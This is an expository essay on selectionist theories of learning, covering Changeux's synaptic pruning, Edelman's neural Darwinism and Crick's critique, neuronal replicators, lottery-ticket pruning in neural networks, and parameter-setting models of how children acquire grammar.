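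Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal (1987) simulated this process in *Neural networks that learn temporal sequences by selection*, drawing on how sparrows learn to sing. A young sparrow hears adult songs and later begins to babble. It then produces four to five times as many syllables as it will need and drops the extra ones as its song stabilizes.

Their network contained up to 50 clusters, each standing for about a hundred neurons, and it produced sequences of activity on its own. The simulation then imposed a repeated sequence of notes on the input. When a connection had helped to drive a cluster, its maximum strength rose by a quarter of the distance to the upper limit if the cluster was active, and fell by 0.2 percent if the cluster stayed silent. Halving that maximum took nearly 350 failures in a row, so one success could do much to secure a connection. After training, the patterns that clashed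 with the input had disappeared, and the network could fill in a missing note.

The network could learn only sequences it could already produce. This makes it properly selectionist, but it doesn't explain how a brain could acquire enough patterns for everything a person learns. Changeux suggested that groups of neurons recombine to generate new hypotheses. Fernando and colleagues object that he described no mechanism by which a recombined group would inherit what was useful in its parent groups. They compare the search to a random walk biased by reward and doubt that it could arrive at a language.

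### Building as well as pruning

In "Is Neural Development Darwinian?" (1996), Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle answered that it mostly is not. They saw the growth of the brain as a long process of construction in which losses play a limited part. The Darwinian view they criticized is older than Changeux. Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues trace it to Wilhelm Roux in the 1880s and later to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who thought that growing nerve fibres compete for space and nutrition.

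Lichtman found in 1977 that, at birth, about five fibres contact each neuron in a small cluster near the rat's salivary gland. A few weeks later, most of these neurons have only one fibre. Over the same weeks, the number of synapses on each neuron rises because the remaining fibre makes many more. The loss of fibres can therefore be mistaken for a net loss of synapses.

Quartz and Sejnowski went further the following year. They argued that activity guides the growth of new branches and connections, so a brain's structure comes partly from the structure of its environment. They called this view *neural constructivism*. If it is right, the genes need not supply pre-representations of everything a child might learn.

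They used the 1994 monkey counts as evidence against selectionism, because the prefrontal cortex loses few synapses in the years when a young monkey learns most. The brain also grows during those years, so a constant density of synapses implies that new ones are forming. They also cited a study of neighbouring cells in the monkey's visual cortex that receive different kinds of signal from the eyes. The synapses on these cells reached the same stages of development almost four weeks apart. The gap narrowed when experimenters made the two kinds of input more alike, which a single internal timetable would not explain.

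Changeux replied in 2012 that blocking activity preserves connections, which fits his theory better than one in which activity builds them. The reply is fair for the muscle, but it concerns what activity does to existing connections, and activity could promote new growth in one place and eliminate surplus endings in another. Reid (1997), in *Evolution might select constructivism*, took a middle position, suggesting that a constructive process in the neurons may underlie a selective process in thought. Changeux concedes in his autobiographical chapter that the role of instruction is still disputed.

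An experiment by Tonghui Xu, Yi Zuo and colleagues (2009) gives some support to both sides. They trained mice to reach through a slit for a seed and watched dendritic spines in the motor cortex. New spines appeared within an hour. Over the following days the mice lost some of their older spines, so the total returned to its starting level, while further training helped the new spines survive. Learning prompted the growth, as Quartz and Sejnowski would expect, and then kept only some of the new spines, as Changeux would expect. The open question is whether the growth already favours useful connections. If practice only makes spines sprout, it produces variants for selection to sort, but if it directs them to the right partners, it instructs the circuit. The images could not settle this because they did not show which nerve fibre each spine had contacted.

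### One round or many

In the simplest version of Changeux's theory, the population consists of the synapses that compete for the same target. These synapses exist before the activity that selects among them, and chance partly determines which ones form. Genes restrict where they can form, so this variation is blind only in the sense that it carries no information about what the animal will experience.

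The Price equation easily describes such a case. Suppose five endings on a muscle fibre have strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and only the strongest survives. The average strength rises from 3 to 5. The survivor has a fitness of 1 and the others 0, so mean fitness is 0.2, and the covariance between fitness and strength is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives 2, which is the whole rise. If the survivor then expands from 5 to 8, the transmission term adds another 3. Both selection and expansion occur in real muscle fibres, where the surviving ending takes over the space the others leave.

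This is subset selection, since the surviving ending does not replicate or produce new variants. Fernando and colleagues therefore call Changeux's original theory selectionist but not Darwinian, describing it as a "one-shot game" in which growth is followed by pruning.

That description slightly oversimplifies what Changeux wrote. In a passage that Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory and the Second Darwinian Revolution*, Changeux says that synapses multiply in successive waves from birth to puberty. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, a later restatement of the theory, about half of a person's synapses form after birth, at about a million a second, in nested waves. If the fibres kept from one wave grow the branches of the next, each round of selection acts on the results of the one before.

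Synapses also form and disappear in adults. In 2002 Joshua Trachtenberg, Karel Svoboda and colleagues imaged the same dendrites in living mice over several weeks. About half of the spines lasted at least a month, and the rest lasted a few days or less. Fernando and colleagues think that repeated growth and pruning of this kind could justify speaking of generations of synapses.

Synapse turnover doesn't always produce new connections. Neuroscience News' *A Day in the Life of a Synapse* reports a study in which inhibitory synapses, which quiet the receiving cell, repeatedly disappeared and came back at the same spots, while excitatory synapses changed partners. Only the excitatory changes therefore provide new connections for activity to select among.

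Turnover supplies repetition and new variants, but a Darwinian process also needs inheritance. Paul Adams suggested in 1998 that a synapse replicates when it strengthens, because it may then release two packets of transmitter instead of one. However, the two copies stay in the same synapse, so they cannot have different fates, as two daughter cells can. New synapses that form beside successful ones would be better candidates for copies. In 2012 Min Fu, Zuo and colleagues found that about a third of the spines that mice grew while learning a movement appeared in clusters, mostly pairs, and that the second spine tended to appear as the first grew larger. If the second spine connected to the same fibre as the first, it would inherit something from it, but nobody has shown that this generally happens.

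Turnover also raises the problem of how a memory can outlast the synapses that hold it. In *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage*, Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff (2015) propose that two neurons usually share several synapses, so the connection can persist while single synapses come and go. In their simulations, such connections kept information for months. If so, the connection between two cells is what lasts, even though activity keeps or discards individual synapses. Experiments have yet to test this closely, and *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* finds little evidence linking how long a memory lasts to particular synapses.

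### Pruned networks and lottery tickets

Engineers prune artificial neural networks too, mainly to reduce the memory and computation they need. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with 61 million weights, removed the connections whose weights were closest to zero, and retrained the rest. They repeated this until 6.7 million weights remained, and the network was as accurate as before.

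Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin then asked whether a small network could have learned the task from the start. After training and pruning a network, they reset each surviving weight to its original random value and trained the small network alone. Cutting a fifth of the weights in each round leaves about 11 percent after ten rounds. On small image-recognition tasks, networks of roughly that size matched the full network's accuracy without needing more training. The same small networks learned more slowly and were less accurate when they started from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery-ticket hypothesis* (2018), that a large random network contains a small "winning ticket" that can match the whole if trained on its own.

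Later results qualified the claim. In 2019 Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that with a higher learning rate, fresh random weights did as well as the original ones. Frankle and others found that in large networks, resetting the weights to their initial values often fails, but resetting them to their values from early in training works. The ticket in a large network is therefore partly a product of early training. Utku Evci and colleagues reported in 2022 that winning tickets tend to relearn the solution the pruned network had already reached, which suggests that the choice of connections carries information from the first training run.

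Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a winning ticket, but said they had not tested this. The existence of a winning ticket does not establish the conjecture, because a network can contain a subnetwork that would have trained well alone even if ordinary training did not pick it out. Ordinary training changes every weight and need not remove any. The experimenters select the ticket, using the results of first training the whole network.

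Networks whose weights never change match Changeux's theory more closely. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues started with a large network with random weights and changed only which connections were in use. They found a subnetwork that recognized images about as well as a smaller network with trained weights. The stock of connections was fixed in advance, as in subset selection. But gradient descent guided the search by adjusting a score for each connection, so the search was not blind.

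Some methods also replace connections during training, as adult brains do. Decebal Mocanu and colleagues (2018) removed the weakest connections at intervals and added new ones at random. Evci and colleagues instead added connections where the gradient was steepest, meaning where a new weight would reduce the error fastest. Using the error to choose new connections made their networks more accurate than those grown at random.

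## Edelman's neural Darwinism

Changeux's theory concerns which synapses survive. Gerald Edelman, who had moved from studying antibodies to studying the brain, proposed in 1978 that selection in the brain acts mainly on *neuronal groups*, which are sets of hundreds or thousands of strongly connected neurons. His book *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1987) developed this proposal into a theory of perception. His review of the same name (Edelman, 1993) added the computer models that followed.

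Edelman wanted to explain how brains work even though their fine wiring differs a great deal, even within one species, and how animals sort the world into kinds that nobody has labelled for them. For example, pigeons that have learned to peck at a few photographs of fish will peck at photographs of other fish. Edelman thought that any computer with wiring as variable as a brain's would produce nonsense, so the brain must somehow make use of the variation.

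### Groups, maps and values

The theory starts with the growth of the brain. Young nerve cells stick to one another using molecules on their surfaces, several of which Edelman's laboratory had discovered. As in Changeux's theory, genes leave much of the detailed wiring to chance. Every region of the brain therefore ends up with many groups of nerve cells that differ slightly in their wiring. Edelman called this collection of groups the *primary repertoire*.

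Experience then acts on this stock. When a signal arrives from the eye or the skin, several groups respond, some more strongly than others. Synapses in the groups that respond well become stronger, so those groups are more likely to respond next time. The favoured circuits make up the *secondary repertoire*. The anatomy hardly changes at this stage, and the weaker groups do not die off as losing nerve endings do on a young muscle. Edelman called this process the "differential amplification" of populations of synapses and contrasted it with evolution, which depends on differential reproduction.

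Edelman's main example was the map of the hand in a monkey's cortex, where each patch responds to touch on one part of the hand. Michael Merzenich and colleagues found that when a monkey loses a finger, the patch for that finger comes to respond to other parts of the hand. The borders between patches move but stay sharp, only one or two cells wide. Edelman argued that if single neurons were competing, rather than groups, cells that respond to different parts of the hand would be mixed together. In 1987 he and his colleagues simulated a patch of cortex in which groups grew by taking over cells from neighbouring groups, and the simulated map also reorganized when its input changed.

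The brain has many such maps. Some areas of the visual cortex respond mainly to colour, others to movement or shape, and no master map combines them. Edelman proposed that we still see one moving red ball because of *re-entry*, a constant exchange of signals in both directions between groups in different maps. The ball activates groups in several maps at once, which strengthens the connections between those groups, so that they come to act together. In a 2005 interview for Web of Stories, Edelman compared re-entry to a string quartet of four stubborn players, each keeping a different time. If invisible threads tied their bodies together, so that each felt the others move, they would gradually begin to play in time.

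One of his simulations showed groups doing this. A long bar moved across the simulated visual field, and groups that responded to different parts of it began to fire in step. They did not do so when two short bars moved at the same speed with a gap between them.

To explain which responses are strengthened, Edelman supposed that evolution has provided animals with *value systems*, simple circuits that respond when something useful happens, such as food reaching the mouth. Their signals strengthen whichever synapses were recently active. These systems specify which outcomes are good, but not what the animal should do.

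### Darwin III

Edelman and his colleagues tested the theory on a series of simulated nervous systems. One of them, Darwin III, had a single movable eye, a four-jointed arm, and a sense of touch at the end of the arm. Random numbers determined its initial neural activity and the movements of the objects around it.

At first Darwin III's eye wandered and its arm moved in all directions. One value circuit responded whenever light fell strongly on the centre of the retina, and it strengthened the synapses that had just been active. Following an object keeps it at the centre of the retina, so the eye began to follow objects without being programmed to. The arm learned to reach out and touch what the eye had found. The experimenters then gave Darwin III 55 objects, with eight trials each. It learned to respond to striped, bumpy objects with a flailing arm movement, thereby dividing the objects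 into two classes.

When the team removed the value networks, Darwin III's behaviour no longer settled into any pattern. Its successor controlled a real, metre-high wheeled robot that learned to collect coloured blocks and sort them by how much light they reflected. It also failed when the team cut its value circuits.

These models show that rules for changing synapses, together with a crude standard of success, can produce useful behaviour in a randomly varying network. That result supports Thorndike's law of effect as much as Edelman's theory. It also fits poorly with Edelman's view that the brain does not compute. Patton and Parisi (1989) point out in *Brains, computation, and selection*, a review of the book, that any theory that runs as a computer program must consist of rules a computer can follow. They add that Edelman's rules differ from most programs because they contain no information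 about the task.

### What Crick thought experience was selecting

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, worked on the brain in his later years. In 1989 he published a hostile review of Edelman's theory titled "Neuronal Edelmanism". He also attacked Edelman's book in a talk at the University of California, San Diego. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he granted that it contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas" but warned the audience not to conclude from them that the whole book was good.

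Crick doubted that experience selects among groups of neurons that already exist. Edelman's simulation of the touch area started with a confused mass of connections, and distinct groups appeared only after the simulated hand was stimulated. Crick thought this change too extreme to call the selection of groups and suggested "group formation" instead. Edelman came close to conceding the point in his 1993 review, where he wrote that in the mature brain the amplification of synapses results in the formation of groups.

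Edelman was vague about what a group is. In one passage of the book, he wrote that all the cells in a group have the same receptive field, meaning they respond to the same part of the skin or the visual scene. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow objected that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex do not have identical receptive fields. Patton and Parisi report that when one of the reviewers asked about this, Edelman replied that he meant similar receptive fields.

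Later experiments mostly favour Crick on this point. In 2005 Kenichi Ohki, Clay Reid and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neighbouring cells in the visual cortex. In cats, neighbours tended to prefer edges at similar angles. In rats, cells with different preferences were mixed together in the salt-and-pepper arrangement Edelman had thought unlikely, though in a different kind of map. So a group need not consist of neighbouring cells with similar preferences.

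Groups of cells defined by their connections exist, but they seem to form gradually. Ho Ko, Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues (2013) studied mice whose eyes had just opened. Many cells already responded selectively to what the mice saw, but cells with similar responses were no more likely than others to be connected. Over the following weeks, new connections formed mainly between cells with similar responses, while unresponsive cells lost connections to one another. A later study also found such wiring in mice raised in the dark, so the wiring does not depend on seeing. In 2016 Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues used light to make a set of cells in the visual cortex of awake mice fire together repeatedly. Afterwards these cells tended to fire together without the light, so repeated joint activity had made a group out of cells the experimenters chose.

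### Almost every neural network

Crick accepted that synapses were being selected. A synapse cannot multiply as a lymphocyte does, but it can become stronger, and he thought it legitimate to treat greater strength as equivalent to more cells. One could then speak of a "theory of synaptic selection", but he objected that "this would describe almost all theories of neural nets", since nearly all explain learning by changes in connection strength.

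Suppose two fibres, A and B, connect to one cell, each with a strength of 2, and learning changes the strengths to 3 and 1. A's share of the total strength rises from a half to three-quarters. If fitness is defined as the ratio of new strength to old, A has a fitness of 1.5 and B a fitness of 0.5, and the Price equation attributes the whole change in A's share to selection. But the figures would be the same if a reward had strengthened A, if A had merely been active at the same time as the cell, or if an engineer had worked out the right strengths and entered them by hand, so calling the change selection does not distinguish between these cases.

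The same goes for artificial networks. If "training selected these connections" means only that some weights grew and others shrank, it is true of practically any training method and adds nothing to the statement that the weights changed. The fitness calculation is also less sound for artificial networks, because their weights can be negative. A weight that goes from −0.1 to 0.2 would have a fitness of −2, which makes no sense as a number of copies or a growth rate.

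Edelman's defenders denied that his models were neural networks of the usual kind. The neurologist Oliver Sacks objected in The New York Review of Books that although artificial networks learn, they are "always instructed what to do". Darwin III does differ in this way from a network trained by comparing each output with the right answer, because Darwin III got only a signal that something good had happened. But a network trained by reinforcement also gets only a score, so the distinction does not set Edelman's theory apart from neural networks in general.

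### Michod's translation

Richard Michod, an evolutionary biologist who reviewed the same theory, was surprised that Crick saw no worthwhile analogy with natural selection, because Michod had "reached a completely opposite conclusion". He matched the two theories term by term. In his account, neuronal groups differ in how well their connections suit a stimulus, just as organisms differ in how well they suit their environment. Groups that respond better at first become more likely to respond again, just as better-suited organisms have more offspring. Rules for changing synapses determine how a group's response changes its later responses, just as rules of inheritance determine how reproductive success changes a population's genes.

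In this translation, the probability of responding replaces reproduction. If a neuronal group responded to a shape 20 percent of the time before learning and 30 percent of the time afterwards, its fitness would be 1.5, even though the group had not been copied.

Whether Edelman's theory counts as Darwinian depends on what the word requires. Fernando and colleagues argue that Crick, Michod and Edelman all missed this and that their argument mixed two meanings of selection. Edelman's theory fits Price's meaning. Each neuronal group corresponds to one of Price's flasks, its pattern of connections to the strength of the solution, and its probability of becoming active to the amount poured. Experience can change this probability, the pattern or both. If groups with better patterns gain more activity than others, this is selection in Price's sense.

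The process Edelman describes is not selection in Maynard Smith's sense, because neuronal groups do not multiply and so cannot inherit anything from one another. For this reason Fernando and colleagues call the theory selectionist but say it should not be called neural Darwinism. Edelman's own position was not far from theirs. According to the published description of his book, the nervous system works in a way that resembles natural selection but "by different mechanisms", and in 1993 he defended "neural Darwinism" only as a metaphor that was "not inappropriate".

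Price's equation also makes Crick's complaint more exact. While groups are still forming, the change within each one may be far larger than the change in their relative strengths, in which case the transmission term outweighs the selection term. Fernando and colleagues accept this problem but say that selection among groups can be strong once they have settled. They also compare group formation to the times in evolution when separate units combined into a new kind of individual, as when different microbes joined to form the first complex cells. The comparison is suggestive at best, because neuronal groups, unlike complex cells, do not reproduce.

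### Why copying helps a search

The dispute over the name is also about which solutions a process can find. Fernando and colleagues argue that a population whose members copy one another can find solutions that other kinds of selection miss. They imagine robots looking for the highest point in a mountain range. Each robot's position stands for a possible solution, and its altitude for the quality of that solution.

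A single robot can search for high ground by taking a random step, checking its altitude, and going back if it is lower than before. This is *hill-climbing*, and it often ends on a minor peak from which every step leads down. Sending out many independent robots helps a little, but any that get stuck are wasted. It is better to give more of the available steps to the robots that are highest up. Fernando and colleagues place Edelman's theory in this last category, along with Changeux's theory and reinforcement learning. In Edelman's theory, experience favours some groups of neurons over others, but a group that does well cannot pass on its wiring.

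In the remaining plan, a robot on high ground can call the others to join it, so that every robot can search from the best place any of them has found. Calling a robot to a new position amounts to copying the position, which puts the method in the same class as natural selection and the immune system.

The team compared these methods on a task in which a simulated robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle while the lighting varied widely. Each candidate solution consisted of a control network and a choice of which camera pixels to use. A perfect score was 1, and random candidates averaged about 0.02. The team allowed each method eight million tests.

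Hill-climbers that worked alone averaged between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the version. A population of hill-climbers that competed for tests but never copied one another averaged 0.38, and its best run reached 0.51. Letting good candidates replicate, with no other change to this method, raised the score to 1 on all 85 runs. A simpler evolving population averaged 0.82.

The comparison isolates the effect of copying, but it covers only one task, which the researchers chose because they expected it to be hard for hill-climbers. The test scores were noisy, and good solutions were few and far apart. Fernando and colleagues report that a hill-climber had beaten an evolving population on a problem designed to suit such populations, and that hill-climbing from many starting points may do as well as a population on smooth problems. They also say that nobody fully understands why populations do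 better when they do. All the methods in their experiment varied candidates at random and did not use the error to compute which way to move, so the results do not show how an evolving population would compare with gradient descent.

### The parent that survives

In 1997 the computer scientist Terry Van Belle identified another advantage of copying. When a bacterium divides and one daughter carries a harmful mutation, the unmutated line survives. When a neuronal group changes, no copy of the old version remains, so a bad change can't be discarded in favor of the original. Van Belle repeated Darwin I, one of Edelman's earliest simulations, and found that groups that could not return to an earlier state failed even at hill climbing, which means improving through small steps. Adding replication improved the results greatly. He concluded that neural Darwinism without replication amounts to a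 random search.

Fernando and colleagues think he went too far, because a system can improve without keeping a copy of its earlier state. One of their examples is Sebastian Seung's 2003 model of a "hedonistic" synapse, which releases its chemical signal only some of the time, at random. Release becomes more likely if a reward follows it, and less likely if a reward follows a failure to release. Punishment has the opposite effects. Single changes may be mistakes, but on average the network drifts towards more reward. Seung compared the random releases to mutations, but he also identified the process mathematically as stochastic gradient ascent, which increases a measure of performance in noisy steps.

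Van Belle's observation also applies to ordinary gradient descent, since each step overwrites the old weights. The reply to it applies too, because the steps usually reduce the loss, so training can make progress without a surviving parent.

### Looking for circuits that copy themselves

Fernando, Szathmáry and others proposed in 2008 that copying happens in brains, an idea they call the *neuronal replicator hypothesis*. The neurobiologist William Calvin had suggested earlier that patterns of activity copy themselves across hexagonal patches of cortex. In *The Six Essentials?* (1997), he distinguished selection that only carves patterns from a full Darwinian process, for which he listed six requirements. His copying mechanism needs a ring of activity around each cell, and Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for one.

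Their own proposal uses two known features of the brain. Many regions connect to each other point by point, so that neighbouring cells in one region connect to neighbouring cells in the other. And many synapses grow stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, but weaker if it fires just after. Suppose a circuit in region A has the useful wiring, and region B has only weak connections among its cells. If cell A1 regularly sets off cell A2, the corresponding cells in B also fire in that order, B1 just before B2, and the connection from B1 to B2 grows stronger. Region B gradually acquires the wiring of region A.

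Different wirings can produce the same order of firing. A1 might set off A2 directly or through A3, so B can copy the wrong wiring. In simulations, the researchers added neurons that corrected these copying errors, and they could then evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a target wiring. Later versions did not need the correcting neurons. Other models copy patterns of activity instead of wiring, using neurons that can stay either on or off.

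As evidence that real brains do something similar, Fernando and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Joshua Young and colleagues of cats with damage to part of the retina. Cells in the visual cortex that had lost their input came to respond to undamaged parts of the retina instead. The way their receptive fields converged suggests they had taken on properties of cells that still had input. This is a limited kind of copying, from one cell to another. Experiments on the hippocampus, a region important for memory, have shown that firing patterns recorded from moving rats can change synapses in a dish, so one requirement for copying is realistic. Neither finding shows a circuit making a copy of itself that can make further copies.

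In 2012 Fernando and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether units of evolution exist in the brain above the level of the synapse. Since then, supporters of the hypothesis have mostly produced better models. In one, a population of recurrent networks stores candidate solutions and passes the better ones to other networks to store. Small errors in recall sometimes combine two candidates into a new one. No experiment has yet shown circuits evolving this way in a living brain.

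### Where Edelman's groups fall short

Edelman's population consists of the groups of neurons in one region that receive the same signals and compete to respond to them. These groups all exist at the same time, unlike the successive movements of Skinner's pigeon. In the primary repertoire, the variation also comes before the feedback, because the groups differ in wiring before the animal has used them. In Crick's cases, the groups form only as signals arrive, so only the synapses can vary before the feedback.

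The differences that arise during growth are blind in the same sense as Changeux's surplus synapses, but the changes that come with learning are not. A synapse strengthens because the cells on either side of it were active at related times, so the signal helps determine the new wiring as well as which wiring is selected. Fernando and colleagues therefore say that such learning rules add many instructed changes to the selection among groups.

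Selection continues throughout life, and each change starts from the neuronal groups as earlier experience has left them. But no group copies its wiring into another, so the brain cannot keep a group that works well unchanged while trying out variations of it elsewhere.

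## Language acquisition as parameter setting

Changeux and Edelman looked for variants in the brain's wiring. Around the same time, linguists proposed more abstract variants, a set of possible grammars that every child is born with. A grammar here is the system of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out these rules from experience alone, because the sentences they hear fit too many different sets of rules.

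*The Study of Language and Language Acquisition*, the opening chapter of a book by the linguist Charles Yang, gives the standard example. A child who hears "Alex is singing" and "Is Alex singing?" might conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "is" or "has") to the front. That rule turns "The woman who is singing is happy" into "Is the woman who singing is happy?" The correct rule moves the auxiliary that follows the whole subject, "the woman who is singing". Yang holds that children very rarely hear the sentences that would show which rule is right. When Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children to ask such questions, none of them made this mistake. Chomsky concluded that children are born knowing that rules apply to phrases, not to positions in a string of words.

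### Principles and parameters

In 1981 Chomsky divided this inborn knowledge, which he called universal grammar, into principles that all languages obey and a limited number of parameters on which they differ. Each parameter has a few possible settings. For example, English speakers put the verb before its object ("read the book") and Japanese speakers put it after ("the book read"). A child already has both options and only has to notice which one the people around her use. A few short sentences whose meaning is obvious should be enough.

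Linguists hoped that setting one parameter would fix several word orders at once, since English speakers put the verb before its object and also say "in Tokyo", while Japanese speakers put the verb after its object and say the equivalent of "Tokyo in". *Triggers* (Gibson and Wexler, 1994) gives a reason to expect more parameters, because Germans put the verb after its object in a subordinate clause but put the word for "that" before the clause it introduces, so one parameter cannot govern both. Forty parameters with two settings each would allow 2⁴⁰ grammars, about a trillion, far too many for a child to try one by one.

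### The case for dropping the word "learning"

In a 1989 article in *Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made parameters part of a larger argument about selection. Like Jerne in 1967, he argued that biologists had repeatedly replaced instruction with selection, and he added that linguists had now independently done the same. He thought psychologists who defended learning were repeating the mistakes of the immunologists who had defended instruction, and he suggested that scientists would do better to stop using the word "learning".

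Unlike Jerne, Piattelli-Palmarini could point to a theory that specified the options. Jerne had himself compared immunity with grammar in his Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System* (1984). He reasoned that a language has at most about a hundred thousand words, whereas an animal can make more than ten million antibodies, so an antibody is more like a sentence than a word. Chomsky had described a generative grammar as a device that specifies an infinite set of sentences, and Jerne thought the antibody repertoire was similarly "open-ended". He added that if the ability to learn any language is encoded in DNA, linguistics would become a branch of biology.

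Jerne's comparison between the immune system and language supports Piattelli-Palmarini less than it seems to. In Jerne's terms, an antigen selects sentences and leaves the grammar unchanged, whereas a child who sets parameters selects a grammar. Nobody supposes that the child already has her future sentences stored.

### A learner that flips one switch

Gibson and Wexler proposed that a child might set parameters by a triggering algorithm. She has one grammar at a time and keeps it as long as it fits the sentences she hears. When a sentence doesn't fit, she flips one parameter at random and keeps the change only if the sentence now fits. She needs no memory of earlier sentences, and nobody has to correct her.

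They tested this on three parameters. One determines whether the subject comes before or after the rest of the clause, and another whether the verb comes before or after its object. The third determines whether the grammar has the *verb-second* rule of German and Dutch, which puts the verb of a main clause second, after exactly one phrase of any kind, as in "Yesterday bought Hans the book". Together these give eight grammars.

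Suppose a child who hears English has arrived at the order verb–object–subject with the verb-second rule on. "Anna reads books" fits, because the rule allows the subject to move to the front and puts the verb second. "Today Anna reads books" does not fit, because the verb comes third. Turning the rule off gives "Today reads books Anna". Keeping the rule on but moving the object before the verb gives the same sentence, because the rule pulls the verb forward again. Keeping the rule on but putting the subject first gives "Today reads Anna books". No single change makes the sentence fit, so she keeps the grammar she has. Changing two parameters together would take her to English, but the algorithm changes only one at a time, so she is stuck at a local maximum.

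Gibson and Wexler found that in six of the 56 possible pairs of starting grammar and target, no series of sentences can lead the child to the target. Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, found that the child can fail in twelve. Gibson and Wexler had counted a pair as safe if some series of sentences led to the target, but a child who changes parameters at random may take another path and get stuck. A child who starts with English word order and hears an object–verb–subject language gets stuck half the time.

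Gibson and Wexler favoured keeping the verb-second rule off until the child has heard a good deal. Berwick and Niyogi calculated that waiting longer makes failure less likely but never rules it out. They preferred to drop the requirement that a change of grammar must help. Their simplest learner moves to a random neighbouring grammar when it meets a sentence that doesn't fit, and stops moving once every sentence fits. It works like Ashby's homeostat and never gets trapped. It also reached the target sooner than the triggering algorithm, though Berwick and Niyogi warn that this might not be true for a different set of grammars.

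Larger sets of parameters are harder for the triggering algorithm. Yang's chapter cites a simulation with twelve parameters, or 4,096 grammars, in which more than a thousand grammars were unreachable even from the best starting point. Stray sentences are also a problem, because English speakers sometimes drop the subject, as in "Seems good to me", and a child who trusts each sentence could keep switching between grammars. Perkins and Hunter (2026) model a learner that avoids this by assuming that a restrictive grammar produced its data with some noise.

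### Grammars that share out probability

Yang's main objection was that children's grammar changes gradually, whereas a child who moved from one grammar to another should change abruptly. For example, English-speaking toddlers often leave out subjects, as in "Tickles me", and gradually stop doing so.

Yang (2004), in *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?*, therefore gives the child all the grammars at once, each with a probability. When the child hears a sentence, she draws a grammar according to these probabilities and tries to analyse the sentence with it. If the analysis works, that grammar's probability goes up, and otherwise it goes down. The rule is based on Bush and Mosteller's, which also underlies the replicator equation for pigeons. Yang writes that the grammars "compete in a Darwinian fashion" and cites Edelman and Piattelli-Palmarini as forerunners.

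With two grammars the consequences are easy to derive. Let p be the probability of the English grammar, which fits every sentence the child hears, and let c be the share of sentences that the rival grammar cannot fit. Each success moves the chosen grammar's probability a fraction γ of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. The child draws the English grammar with probability p, and p rises by γ(1 − p). She draws the rival and succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and p falls by γp. She draws the rival and fails with probability (1 − p)c, and p rises by γ(1 − p). Adding these up gives

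expected change in p = γ c (1 − p)

So the speed of learning depends on how often the child hears a sentence that the rival grammar cannot parse. Yang's estimates fit this. About 25 percent of the sentences English-speaking adults say to children are questions with words like "who" or "what", and children learn very early that these words go at the front. About 7 percent of French sentences show that the verb comes before the adverb, and French children know this by twenty months. Only 1.2 percent of English sentences contain a "there" or "it" that only fills the subject position, and English children don't use subjects reliably until about three.

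These are only a few cases, with ages from different studies, and almost any theory in which children learn from examples would predict that more common patterns come first. The pattern of errors is better evidence for inborn grammars. Chinese speakers can leave out a subject when the context makes it clear, but not in a sentence that has moved an object to the front. Adam, an American boy whose speech researchers recorded over several years, seemed to follow the same restriction. He dropped the subject in only 6 of 215 questions about an object or another argument of the verb ("Who hit?" for "Who did he hit?"). Of his 120 questions without a subject, 114 asked things like "where" or "how". Yang infers that Adam was sometimes using a Chinese type of grammar that he had never heard.

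Other researchers attribute the missing subjects to young children's limited memory and speech. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) combines the two explanations by giving Yang's learner a parameter that changes as the child develops.

Yang's learner resembles natural selection only in part. Rewards alone change the English grammar's probability p by γ c p (1 − p), which is the replicator equation. Punishing the rival grammar adds γ c (1 − p)², so the English grammar would gain even from a probability of zero, whereas a species with no members cannot reproduce. If each grammar fails on some sentences, the adult keeps both, which Yang uses to explain how languages change over generations.

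### Choosing from a menu

Both algorithms amount to subset selection, because every grammar the child could end up with is available at birth and experience only determines which she keeps. Parameter setting is therefore closer to Burnet's original theory than to the germinal centre. Yang's learner has a real population, since its grammars coexist and affect one another's chances. The triggering learner has only one grammar at a time, and Yang calls it "transformational", the biologist Richard Lewontin's term for what Sober called developmental change. But it still tries variants and rejects those that fail, much as Campbell's solitary thinker does.

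Parameter setting still involves learning. A child in Kyoto and a child in Leeds start out alike and end up with different grammars, and only what they heard can account for the difference. Identifying one grammar among a trillion takes the answers to forty yes-or-no questions, and the child gets those answers from other people. Yang accepts all of Chomsky's inborn grammar and still writes that parameter values "must be learned on the basis of linguistic experience". Piattelli-Palmarini presented his argument as showing that children don't learn a language, but it is an argument about how they learn one.

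The set of possible parameter settings must also have an origin, and he did not want to attribute it to natural selection. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, mention his article alongside the views of Chomsky and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who suggested that language might be a side effect of other changes, such as a larger brain. Haukioja, in *Language, Parameters, and Natural Selection*, remarks that this tradition makes language a "qualitative leap", which is hard to reconcile with evolution in small steps.

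Pinker and Bloom thought natural selection could have produced the menu of parameters, and they used a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan to explain why it would leave some choices open. Each simulated animal had twenty connections, which its genes either fixed or left for it to set by trial and error, and only one combination of all twenty was useful. Animals whose genes fixed some connections correctly found the rest sooner and had more offspring, so correct genes spread. Once only a few connections remained open, nearly every animal could learn them quickly, so fixing them too brought little advantage. A partly fixed, partly open design could evolve this way, though the animals had only one right answer and a child's parameters have several.

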